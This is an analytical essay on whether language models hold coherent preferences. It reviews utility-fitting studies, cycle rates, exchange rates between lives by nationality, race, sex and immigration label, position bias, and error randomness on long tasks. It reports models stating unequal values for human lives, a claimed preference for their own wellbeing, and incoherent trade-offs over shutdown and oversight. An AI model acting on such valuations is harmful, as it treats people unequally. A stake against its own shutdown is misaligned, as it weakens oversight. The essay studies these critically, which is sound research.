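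Suppose someone asks the agent about each pair once. It may pick Danish over Portuguese, Portuguese over Polish, and Polish over Danish, with a probability of 0.841 × 0.691 × 0.067, or 3.9%. It may also make the opposite choice on all three pairs, with a probability of 0.159 × 0.309 × 0.933, or 4.6%. Both sets of answers form a cycle, so the total probability of a cycle is about 8.5%. The underlying ranking is still perfectly consistent, because the three means never change. If the agent chose at random, the probability of a cycle would be 25%.

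The 8.5% cycle rate depends on the number of answers per pair and on the options. If someone asked this agent about each pair 20 times and took the majority answer, the results would form a cycle less than once in 100,000 attempts. With means of 5, 0 and −5, even single answers would almost never form a cycle. Cycle rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different options or numbers of repetitions.

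Definitions also differ in how strictly the choices must follow the ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models rank seven moral principles. Its weak utility model requires the choices on every pair to agree with the ranking at least half the time, while its high certainty model raises that threshold to 90%. The purchasing agent would meet the weak standard but not the stricter one, because it reaches 90% only when choosing between Danish and Polish contracts.

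### How well the utilities fit

Mazeika and colleagues report three main measures. Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. The cycle rate is the share of randomly chosen triples of outcomes in which the choices form a cycle. Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs left out of the fitting for which the fitted utilities correctly predict the option the model chose more often.

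They also put a simulated coin-flipper through the same procedure. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for the coin-flipper. The coin-flipper scores above 50% because 20 flips rarely split evenly, and the more common side averages about 59% of the flips. Held-out accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the coin-flipper.

The paper gives cycle rates as logarithms, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the coin-flipper, which correspond to about 2.5% and 33%. The 33% is odd because coin flips should give 25%, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts cycles. The paper also reports that cycle rates fall below 1% for the largest models, so GPT-4o must not be among those with the lowest rates. Its 2.5% is still far below both 25% and 33%.

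These results are easier to interpret when compared with two imaginary choosers. The first flipped a coin once for each pair and always repeats the resulting answer, so it has many isolated biases and no ranking. The second sorts the outcomes into six equally large grades, from terrible to excellent. It always picks the outcome with the higher grade and flips a coin when the grades are the same.

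| Chooser | Average confidence | Cycle rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper (measured) | 58.7% | 33% | 50.3% |
| Fixed arbitrary answers (calculated) | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Six grades (calculated) | 93% | 0.7% | 92% |
| GPT-4o (measured) | 90.3% | 2.5% | 92.0% |

The chooser with fixed arbitrary answers is more confident than GPT-4o, so high confidence doesn't show that preferences are organised. Mazeika and colleagues also say that confident preferences could be "merely random arrangements". Held-out accuracy can distinguish organised preferences from isolated biases, because unrelated biases don't help to predict one another.

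The fitted utilities predict the six-grade chooser's choices as accurately as GPT-4o's, even though the chooser has no precise value for most outcomes. Five out of six random pairs contain outcomes from different grades, and the utilities predict all of those correctly, plus half of the remaining pairs by luck. An accuracy of 92% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o makes finer distinctions than the six-grade chooser, though it may well do so.

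All three measures improve as models become more capable. The researchers measure capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across models, MMLU scores correlate at 0.87 with confidence, 0.76 with held-out accuracy and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. Larger models may just understand the questions better, so the trend need not mean that a value system is emerging. Smaller models more often choose the same letter whatever the options are, which counts as indifference once the two orders are pooled. Better comprehension would therefore raise confidence and accuracy even if smaller and larger models had absorbed much the same opinions. Many of the models also belong to the same two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so they aren't independent evidence.

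### Do the utilities extend to gambles?

A ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine how an agent will treat risk. An agent that maximises expected utility must value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries in the forced choices and fitting a utility to each one, as for any other outcome. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has a fitted utility of −1. A 50% chance of each should have a utility of 0, and an 80% chance of $100 with a 20% chance of $0 should have a utility of 0.6. The average gap between the fitted and calculated utilities is smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with MMLU scores is −0.87.

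This test is more demanding than checking for cycles because it depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 300, 2 and 1, but the average of the first and last number is 2 in one case and 150.5 in the other. In the Thurstonian model, the distances come from how often one outcome beats another, while in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they come from choices between lotteries. The two scales don't logically have to agree, so it is informative that they agree more closely in stronger models.

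The researchers also used implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of that event should equal the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates' victories, weighted by how likely each is. The gap between the two again shrinks as models become more capable, though the correlation is weaker, at −0.68. Copying percentages from the question can't explain this result, because the question contains none.

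However, a model that judged only how good a description sounds might pass part of this test. A description of a 50-50 lottery between a good outcome and a bad one sounds middling, and the lottery's expected utility is midway between those of the two outcomes. Lopsided lotteries are harder to pass this way, because a 95% chance of $100 should be worth nearly as much as $100 itself. The paper sets no threshold for passing. It reports that stronger models come closer to maximising expected utility in these answers, but this doesn't show that any of them does so.

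### Does a model value means to an end?

People value some things for what they lead to, which philosophers call instrumental value. Mazeika and colleagues looked for it in language models using 20 scenarios that they describe as two-step Markov processes. Each starting state leads to one of two final states with fixed probabilities. In one scenario, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of being promoted and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

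If promotion is worth 2, burning out is worth −1, and working hard matters only for its consequences, then working hard should be worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, and not working hard should be worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. The researchers fitted a utility to each of the four states, then looked for the values of the two final states that best reproduced all four utilities in this way. The remaining error, which they call the instrumentality loss, falls as models become more capable, with a correlation of −0.56.

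Some of this fit would appear whatever the model's preferences, because the researchers adjust two values to match four utilities. As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The loss was then much higher and no longer fell as models became more capable.

The control shows that the utilities follow how the world usually works, but not that the model worked out the value of hard work from its consequences. People write approvingly of both hard work and promotions, so a model that had learned to rate each sentence by how good it sounds would give both a high utility. Its utilities would therefore fit the realistic probabilities but not the unrealistic ones. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the result points to goal-directed planning. A better test of planning would be to tell the model that Bob's employer dismisses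 its hardest workers and see whether the utility of working hard drops.

### Do different models have the same utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and around 0 when they are unrelated. The more capable two models are, the more similar their utilities tend to be, even if different companies built them. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the five models' utilities for the same outcome varied. This spread shrinks as capability rises, with a correlation of −0.98, the strongest trend in the paper. They suspect that the models become more alike because developers train them on overlapping text.

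Unlike shared mistakes on exams, these results are direct evidence that models from different developers at least state similar preferences.

Part of the convergence may just reflect less random error. Suppose two models have the same underlying values, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities is random error. Their fitted utilities will then have a correlation of about 0.5. If the random error falls to 5%, the correlation rises to about 0.95, although neither model's values have changed. A utility function fits less capable models' choices less well, so their utilities would look less alike even if all the models had the same values.

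The outcome descriptions also don't specify the starting situation. A model that believes doctors can already cure cancer may give a low utility to news of a cure, while a model that values health just as much but doesn't believe a cure exists gives it a high one. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it causes little distortion in practice.

### Later studies of the fit

Researchers have since reproduced the good fit in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four narrow domains instead of one broad list of outcomes. In three domains, each outcome is a number of lives saved among followers of a religion, members of an animal species or citizens of a country. The outcomes in the fourth are policy proposals.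 Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 across the 28 combinations of model and domain, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000.

Accuracy was highest for religions, at 0.986 on average, and lowest for policies, at 0.921. This may be because a simple preference for saving more lives predicts many choices in the first three domains, while no equally simple rule predicts choices between policies. The fit didn't depend much on model size. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 0.936, slightly below Qwen3.6 Plus at 0.956, the highest of the seven models.

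For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) took 48 teaching principles from a panel of experts and wrote three scenarios for each, one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 then chose between all 10,296 pairs of the 144 scenarios, rather than a sample of pairs, ten times each. Only 0.22% of the sampled triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79% of the choices. The paper doesn't describe a held-out set, but this matters little because 288 parameters are too few to memorise 10,296 pairs. A bigger concern is that a third of the scenarios deliberately contradict a teaching principle, which probably makes many of the choices easy.

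Utilities can miss 7% of the choices even when there are almost no cycles. The six-grade chooser also combines errors with very few cycles, because its errors all involve outcomes it rates equally, and it can form a cycle only when all three outcomes share a grade.

Studies of economic choices also find few cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates how models trade off payoff against risk, gives OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B a perfect transitivity score of 1.000. The lowest score, 0.957, went to Qwen 3 8B. The models were less consistent when the options were nearly identical, because position bias then influenced the choice.

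### What a good fit rules out, and what it leaves open

The fitted utilities would predict only about half of the held-out choices if a model answered at random, if it followed only position bias and the researchers pooled both orders, or if it had a separate, unrelated bias on every pair. None of these can explain an accuracy of 92% or 94%. The stronger models' preferences are therefore largely consistent with one another, at least in answers to this kind of question.

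The evidence for complete preferences is weaker, because a forced choice produces an answer for every pair even if the model has no preference. A 50-50 split may mean indifference or one of Thornley's preferential gaps, and average confidence doesn't show which.

A single fitted ranking may also be an average of several. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may use different rankings on different occasions, each consistent, and that pooling the answers makes the model look incoherent. Suppose an agent ranks Danish, Portuguese, Polish on a third of its runs; Portuguese, Polish, Danish on another third; and Polish, Danish, Portuguese on the rest. Over many runs, it chooses Danish over Portuguese two-thirds of the time, and does the same for Portuguese over Polish and Polish over Danish, so the pooled answers form a cycle even though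 no single run contains one.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an average can look stable even when the runs differ. If an agent firmly favours Danish suppliers on 70% of its runs and Portuguese ones on the other 30%, the fitted utilities will show a moderate preference for Danish suppliers. The Thurstonian model would attribute the variation to independent noise in each answer. But if the agent keeps the same ranking throughout a run, all 200 orders in that run will favour the same country's suppliers, and the variation won't average out within the run.

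High overall accuracy can also hide local contradictions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests for these by building a seven-step ladder of related statements and comparing each step with 30 statements from outside the ladder. For example, the steps might be discounts from 1% to 7%, and the outside statement might be an offer of faster delivery. The model should choose the discount over faster delivery more often as the discount grows. But it may rank the seven discounts correctly against one another and still choose the 3% discount over faster delivery more often than the 5% one. A few such reversals would barely change the accuracy on hundreds of random pairs.

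Even a perfect fit wouldn't show where the ranking came from. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to language models' choices between films and finds that they tend to favor films that critics admire. A model that has read thousands of reviews could rank films consistently by repeating the critics' consensus, without caring which film anyone watches. It could rank the 500 outcomes the same way, by how warmly people write about them. This would also explain why models trained on similar text have similar utilities.

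A utility function can also be fitted to values that aren't the model's own. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as various US politicians and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The model had learned enough about these people to produce a different ranking for each. When nobody assigns the model a role, its answers may reflect its own values in some deeper sense, or they may describe another character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. A utility function would fit the answers in either case, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

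The fit also does not show that the ranking causes any action. Zhou and Ackerman warn against assuming that a model will work harder for an outcome just because it ranks that outcome highly. If a purchasing agent consistently chooses "A Danish firm wins the contract" over "A Portuguese firm wins the contract" in a questionnaire, the fitted utilities will predict its answers to similar questions. But when the agent compares actual offers, it also has prices, delivery times and its employer's instructions to consider, and may give no weight to where the supplier is based.

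## Do the preferences survive a change in how the question is asked?

A purchasing agent might favour Danish suppliers when its instructions say "choose a supplier" but not when they say "get the best deal". A utility function fitted to its choices under the first instruction could describe those choices accurately and still mislead a company that uses the second. Mazeika and colleagues tried several rewordings and found that the utilities stayed much the same. But their best-known result, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries many times more than lives in others, depends on the size of the gaps between utilities, which are much more fragile than the overall ranking.

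### From choices to exchange rates

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that an agent would give up for another. To calculate rates for human lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes in which some number of people from a given country survive a terminal illness. They fitted a utility to each combination of country and number, as they had for their 500 general outcomes, and then drew a curve through the utilities for each country X:

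U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by 2.30 with every tenfold increase in N. The slope a measures how strongly utility depends on N. Because ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of saving one person.

Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 0 for Japan and −1.15 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 0. Saving ten Americans has a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 − 1.15, which is also 0, so the exchange rate is ten Americans to one Japanese person. When a is the same for both countries, the rate is e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a), however many people are involved.

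When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of lives. If the American curve has a slope of 0.4 and b is −0.5, one Japanese life is worth about 3.5 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 1,100 American lives, or about 11 each. The paper says it combines "forward and backward comparisons" to get one rate, but gives no formula.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In their chart of 11 countries, GPT-4o values Nigerian lives most, followed by Pakistani and Indian lives, and American lives least. By a similar calculation for religions, it would trade ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they treat the exchange rates as values that appear only across many choices.

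### How much the calculation adds

The ten-to-one claim comes from one-letter answers to a questionnaire. To treat it as a prediction of how GPT-4o would divide a relief budget between two countries, we have to accept the Thurstonian model, the logarithmic curve, the conversion of a utility gap into a number of people, and the assumption that GPT-4o would make the same trade when lives depended on it.

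The conversion is especially sensitive to the slope because it divides by it, so a mild preference and a nearly absolute one can produce the same exchange rate. If the slope is 0.2, a utility gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. With variances that add up to 1, the model then chooses one Japanese person over one American 68% of the time. If the slope is 1, the same rate requires a gap of 2.30, and the model chooses the Japanese person 99% of the time.

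A shallow slope also means that the model's choices depend little on how many lives are at stake. With a slope of 0.2, it would choose to save ten Americans over one only 68% of the time. The high exchange rate would then reflect this insensitivity to numbers as much as any preference between countries. An exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the slope.

The researchers checked how well the curves fit, described the fit as often very good, and left out any entity whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. At that limit, a curve typically misses by about 0.22 in utility. A miss of that size changes the equivalent number of people by a factor of 1.25 when the slope is 1, but by a factor of 3 when the slope is 0.2. The fitted line averages over several points, so its own error should be smaller. Still, the cut-off allows much more uncertainty about exchange rates when the slope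 is shallow.

### What does the question ask?

In the question, the model reads two "observations about the state of the world" and is asked which implied state it would prefer. It isn't told that choosing one group means letting the other die, so it could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

How welcome news is depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who reads "Doctors in Finland save a patient from cholera" learns of a rescue, but also learns that someone in Finland had cholera, which is surprising and bad. If the same sentence were about a country in the middle of a cholera epidemic, the reader would learn little except that the patient was saved. A reader could therefore prefer the second piece of news while valuing both patients equally.

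Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, responded to this objection in an online discussion. He said the researchers had meant the model to compare states of the world against an assumed starting point. He also pointed out that people everywhere die of terminal illnesses, so learning that some people in a country have one adds little. He said that adding the phrase "who would otherwise die" left the sizes of the utilities much the same. His point about terminal illness answers the cholera example fairly well, but his reply doesn't show that the model understood the choice as a trade-off.

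Another participant in the discussion tested this by rerunning the experiment with the researchers' code and stating both consequences in each option. For example, the model read that 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, instead of only that 600 Christians survive. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the rates still weren't exactly one to one. Mazeika replied that stating the deaths describes a different state of the world, so the utilities needn't match.

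His reply defends the claim that the utilities are coherent, but the original ten-to-one figure is still a poor estimate of how GPT-4o trades lives. If the two wordings mean the same thing, GPT-4o's exchange rates change with the wording. If they mean different things, only the new wording describes a trade of some lives for others, and it gives much lower rates.

The claim that GPT-4o is selfish has a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues report that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a smaller test, the same participant found that GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" much more when the prompt didn't describe "you" as an AI assistant. It valued healthy years even less when the prompt mentioned an AI assistant without the word "you". The model may have read "you" as addressing a person, in which case a high value for "you" isn't evidence of selfishness.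 The test casts doubt on the original claim but doesn't refute it, because it used a smaller model than GPT-4o.

### Rewordings that change little

Many other changes have little effect. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalisation and spacing, added typos and renamed the options from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue. They also replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" The fitted utilities for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions. Changing the temperature also made little difference, with correlations above 0.99.

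In a check closer to an agent's working conditions, the researchers placed the questions after long records of software repair, including a bug report, code and a proposed fix. The utilities again stayed close to the originals and drifted little as the model saw more of the record. A fitted ranking can therefore survive a lot of unrelated text. The test doesn't show what happens when the text is relevant to the choice, as a company's purchasing policy would be.

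These checks make it unlikely that the ranking is due to punctuation or the labels A and B. But a high correlation across a wide range of outcomes is only weak evidence that exchange rates between similar outcomes are stable. Suppose the utilities of 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording shifts 11 of them, one for each country, up or down by 0.46. The correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.998. Yet if utility changes by 0.2 per unit of the natural log of the number of lives, a shift of 0.46 changes the value of a country's lives tenfold. The correlation stays high because it mostly reflects large differences that hold under every wording, such as an asteroid impact ranking far below a gift of $500,000.

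### Two names for the same people

In October 2025, a blogger writing as Arctotherium used a similar method and published exchange rates for newer models. The forum post *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* reproduces the main results. Large differences persisted in most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people one eighth as much as saving Black people and one eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people only one twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave results close to GPT-5's. Of the models Arctotherium tested, only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally by both race and sex.

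The differences between the sexes were smaller. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, but the strength of the preference varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one woman at about 1.5 men, and GPT-5 Mini valued one woman at 4.35 men.

These results make it hard to dismiss the original rates as a quirk of GPT-4o, because models from several companies show similar tendencies on this kind of question. But the rerun repeats the original method, so the same doubts about what the question means apply to it. Agreement between models can show that a pattern is widespread, but the rates could still be wrong.

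The immigration results in effect include a test of wording, because two of the categories, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", refer to largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked undocumented immigrants highest of all the groups and illegal aliens second from the bottom, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It valued one undocumented immigrant more than 40 native-born Americans, whom it ranked above illegal aliens. It valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 ICE agents, and preferred saving one illegal alien to saving 100 ICE agents. If these rates are consistent, the model valued the same person between 40 and 70 times as much when the category was "undocumented immigrants" as when it was "illegal aliens".

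GPT-5 shows a smaller gap. It valued one illegal alien as much as about three ICE agents, and one legal immigrant as much as about 33. It valued every kind of immigrant except illegal aliens roughly equally, so the change of name changes the value by a factor of about 11.

No plausible theory of what a life is worth explains these gaps. People who write "illegal alien" tend to disapprove of the people they are describing, so the simplest explanation is that the models respond partly to how warmly people write about a group under each name. We can't use the utility a model attaches to one name to predict how it will treat the same person under another description.

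If the purchasing agent's preference for Danish suppliers comes from the associations of the word "Danish", it may disappear when the listings give only a company name and a street address in Aarhus.

### Does reasoning remove the differences?

These exchange rates might also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. The standard question tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B", so it can't write out any reasoning first. In the online discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", and that the researchers would soon add this result to the paper. He compared the two sets of answers to quick and deliberate human judgments, and accepted that the models don't have a single utility function.

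The version of the paper that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 repeats the ten-to-one figure. Its account of the exchange rates and its section on robustness don't report any test with reasoning. Without published numbers, readers can't tell whether "much closer" means a rate of three to one or 1.1 to one. The forum post on newer models doesn't answer this either, because it doesn't specify whether those models reasoned before answering.

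If the effect is as large as Mazeika suggested, the original rates are much less relevant to agents that reason about important decisions. They would still be relevant when a model answers without reasoning. A company that sorts a million short messages, for example, may turn reasoning off to save money.

It is also unclear why reasoning has this effect. A model may correct its answer because its written reasoning shows that nationality is no ground for choosing one life over another. Or it may identify the question as one about equality and give the answer its developers rewarded. The first kind of correction should carry over to a task where nationality appears only in passing, such as ranking hospital referrals, but the second might not, because nothing in the referrals would indicate that equality is at issue.

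### Position bias as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias, a separate problem, doesn't undermine their results. They interpret a model's always answering "A" as a sign that it has no preference between the options, since the question offers no answer for indifference.

In the researchers' example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It takes the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000, in either order. At $3,000, it answers "A" both times, so its choice depends on which option comes first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" when it had no clear preference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers found that averaging results from the two orders made utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

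The reply works well when position alone decides the choice. A model that always chooses x when it comes first and never when it comes second averages 50% across the two orders, which is the right score for a model that doesn't favour x over y.

Averaging over both orders works less well when the model has a preference and position also affects its answer. If a model chooses x 100% of the time when x comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 80%. A model that chooses x 80% of the time in both orders gets the same score. The first model favours x in both positions, so indifference can't explain why the order shifts its answers by 40 percentage points.

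Averaging over both orders can suggest the wrong preference for a particular task. If the model chooses x 100% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, the average of 60% suggests a mild preference for x. But a company whose software always lists x second would see the model choose y 80% of the time.

A simpler explanation for the car example is that the first position may add a fixed bonus to an option's utility, just as the purchasing agent adds 4 points for a Danish supplier. The bonus would decide the choice at $3,000, where the options are close, but not at $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging the two orders would improve the fit here too, because the bonus helps each option equally often. So we can't tell from the example or the better fit whether the model is expressing indifference or favouring a position.

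If an option gets a bonus from its position, averaging the two orders also understates how strong preferences are. Suppose a language model chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 79%, but in a Thurstonian model with a fixed position bonus, the language model would choose x about 88% of the time without the bonus.

Raising the $3,000 slightly would help separate the explanations. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" in both orders, either the position bonus outweighs the extra $100 or the model has one of Thornley's preferential gaps. The published example goes straight from $3,000 to $10,000, so it doesn't show how wide the undecided range is.

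Some position bias does seem to settle choices between options the model likes about equally, as with GPT-4o in the product tests by Buecheler and colleagues. But Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product in nearly every trial of those tests. If this was indifference, the model had no preference in nearly all of the comparisons, and its choices reveal very little about what it values.

### Letting the model decline to choose

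A more direct way to test for indifference is to let the model express it. *Mind the Gap*, a January 2026 study of 24 language models, compared forced choices with questions that also accept answers such as "equal" and "depends". Allowing these answers in questions about a model's stated values removed many weak preferences that a forced choice would have counted, and the remaining stated preferences agreed better with the model's choices in specific dilemmas. But when the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the models declined to choose so often that the agreement fell to around zero or below.

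The second result is partly a measurement problem, because a correlation based on the few remaining choices is unreliable. It still shows how much of the apparent structure can come from forcing a choice. Suppose a model answers "equal" to 90 of 100 questions about Japanese and American lives, chooses the Japanese life in 8, and chooses the American life in 2. If it leans the same way on the other 90 questions when forced to choose, the results will show an 80% preference for the Japanese life. The leaning may be real, but the model would normally not act on it if it could treat the two lives equally.

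However, tie-breaking can't easily explain an exchange rate of ten to one. A model that values all lives equally, and favours Japan only when the numbers match, should still save two Americans over one Japanese person, so its exchange rate would lie between one and two. To reach ten, the model must also largely ignore the numbers, have a stronger preference, or misread the question.

Surveys of values show a related instability. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell examined studies that use survey questions to match language models to human cultures. They found that the results varied considerably with the format of the questions, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others. The second finding is stronger evidence against organised preferences, because a change of format might only add noise to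 a stable set of values.

In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson and colleagues looked for trade-offs on subjects that concern AI systems themselves, such as shutdown, deletion and human oversight. They tested eight models on six categories of scenario, for a total of 48 model-category combinations, and varied the severity of each scenario to see whether the model's choices responded in an orderly way. Severity had a statistically significant relationship with the choices in 23 combinations. Only 5 of the 48 met the study's standard for meaningful coherence, which required a model to adapt to the severity or switch at a recognisable threshold.

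This is consistent with GPT-4o's high held-out accuracy, which rests largely on easy pairs. A model can rank an asteroid impact below a kayak without having a stable preference about how to trade oversight against capability. The study suggests that a model's organised preferences may not extend to the subjects that worry safety researchers most.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, reports more favourable results in a narrower field. The models' choices between payoffs and risks were coherent in their economic content, with the almost perfect transitivity scores reported earlier. But the choices also changed with economically irrelevant features of the question, so the models fell short of invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the options lead to the same choice. Transitivity doesn't guarantee invariance. An agent that always ranks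 Danish above Portuguese above Polish under one wording, and always reverses that ranking under another, is perfectly transitive under each.

Changes in spelling, language, labels and unrelated context therefore mostly make the ranking less clear, if they affect it at all. Stating who dies, or letting the model reason, appears to shrink the exchange rates without necessarily reversing their order. Renaming a group can move it from one end of the ranking to the other. Swapping the order of two close options can reverse the choice between them, and allowing "equal" as an answer can remove the preference.

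### Why an average over wordings can hide a bias

Researchers usually respond to this sensitivity by averaging over several wordings, which reduces the effect of any one wording's quirks. This makes sense for describing a model in general, but a company usually writes one instruction and uses it for every order.

Suppose researchers test the purchasing agent with four equally reasonable instructions, and it chooses the Danish supplier 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% of the time. The average is 55%, the same mild leaning as before. But a company that uses the first instruction will send about 9,000 of its 10,000 orders to Denmark, and one that uses the fourth will send about 2,000, so the average is a poor guide to what either company will see.

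In the random utility model, differences between wordings become part of each option's variance, so they look like noise. But for a company that always uses the same wording, the effect of that wording is a bias, because it is consistent rather than random.

If many companies write their own instructions, their biases may partly cancel across the market, although each company still has its own. If they all buy the same purchasing software, they share its wording and the order in which it lists suppliers, so their biases are in the same direction.

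## Do failures become more random or more consistent on longer tasks?

A model answers a questionnaire one letter at a time, but a purchasing agent may read, compare and calculate for an hour before it places an order. The agent could make a different mistake on every run or the same one each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of models' error grows the longer they reason or act. They also found that larger models sometimes make more random errors than smaller ones, which seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences grow more coherent with scale. The result about length is fairly robust, though it doesn't show that length causes the randomness. The result about size depends on how one measures randomness, and we can't learn much about a model's goals from either result.

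The phrase "hot mess" comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the study. He pointed out that people who fear a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal also assume it will pursue that goal consistently, although humans often undermine their own plans. He had five people rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. These rankings are only the opinions of 11 people, and they may partly reflect how simple something looks from outside. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay notes that an agent can seem less coherent while being more goal-directed.

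### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues apply the standard split of squared error to repeated attempts at a question with a known target. They measure the bias from the average attempt to the target, and the variance around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if the attempts vary but are right on average. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

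Suppose the purchasing agent fills in a customs form, and a checker scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the agent passes with probability p, its average score is p and the target is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). These add up to a total error of 1 − p, which is the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which equals p. An agent that passes 20% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.2, and one that passes 90% of the time has 0.9.

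Over many pass/fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would pass if the agent tried again. Suppose the agent passes one form 90% of the time and never passes another. In 100 attempts at each, it fails about 10 times on the first form and 100 times on the second. If it retried all 110 failures, about 9 would pass, so the error-incoherence is about 0.08.

### What the experiments found

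The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The models answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU. For both, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples and collected three answers per question with each set. The models also worked as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the new code works. They attempted every task 30 times, with up to 250 messages per attempt. Finally, the models answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

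Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer on the question sets and took more actions on SWE-bench. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about disconnection, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but higher error-incoherence on the hardest, because variance fell more slowly than bias as size increased. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

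*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the emphasis on these increases. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The post notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence falls with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rises only slightly in the hardest. One of the study's authors replied that two of three settings show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are the survey of opinions and an experiment with tiny networks, and the results are mixed in the third, the only one that uses actual language models.

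Hägele and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that looks for a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

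However, the networks ran at temperature zero, so a network should follow the same path every time it starts from the same point. The variance presumably comes from differences between starting points. For example, a network that always stopped one metre short of the lowest point would end up north of it from some starts and south of it from others, so its average position would be about right. The measure would count this repeatable fault as random error.

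### Why a better model can look more random

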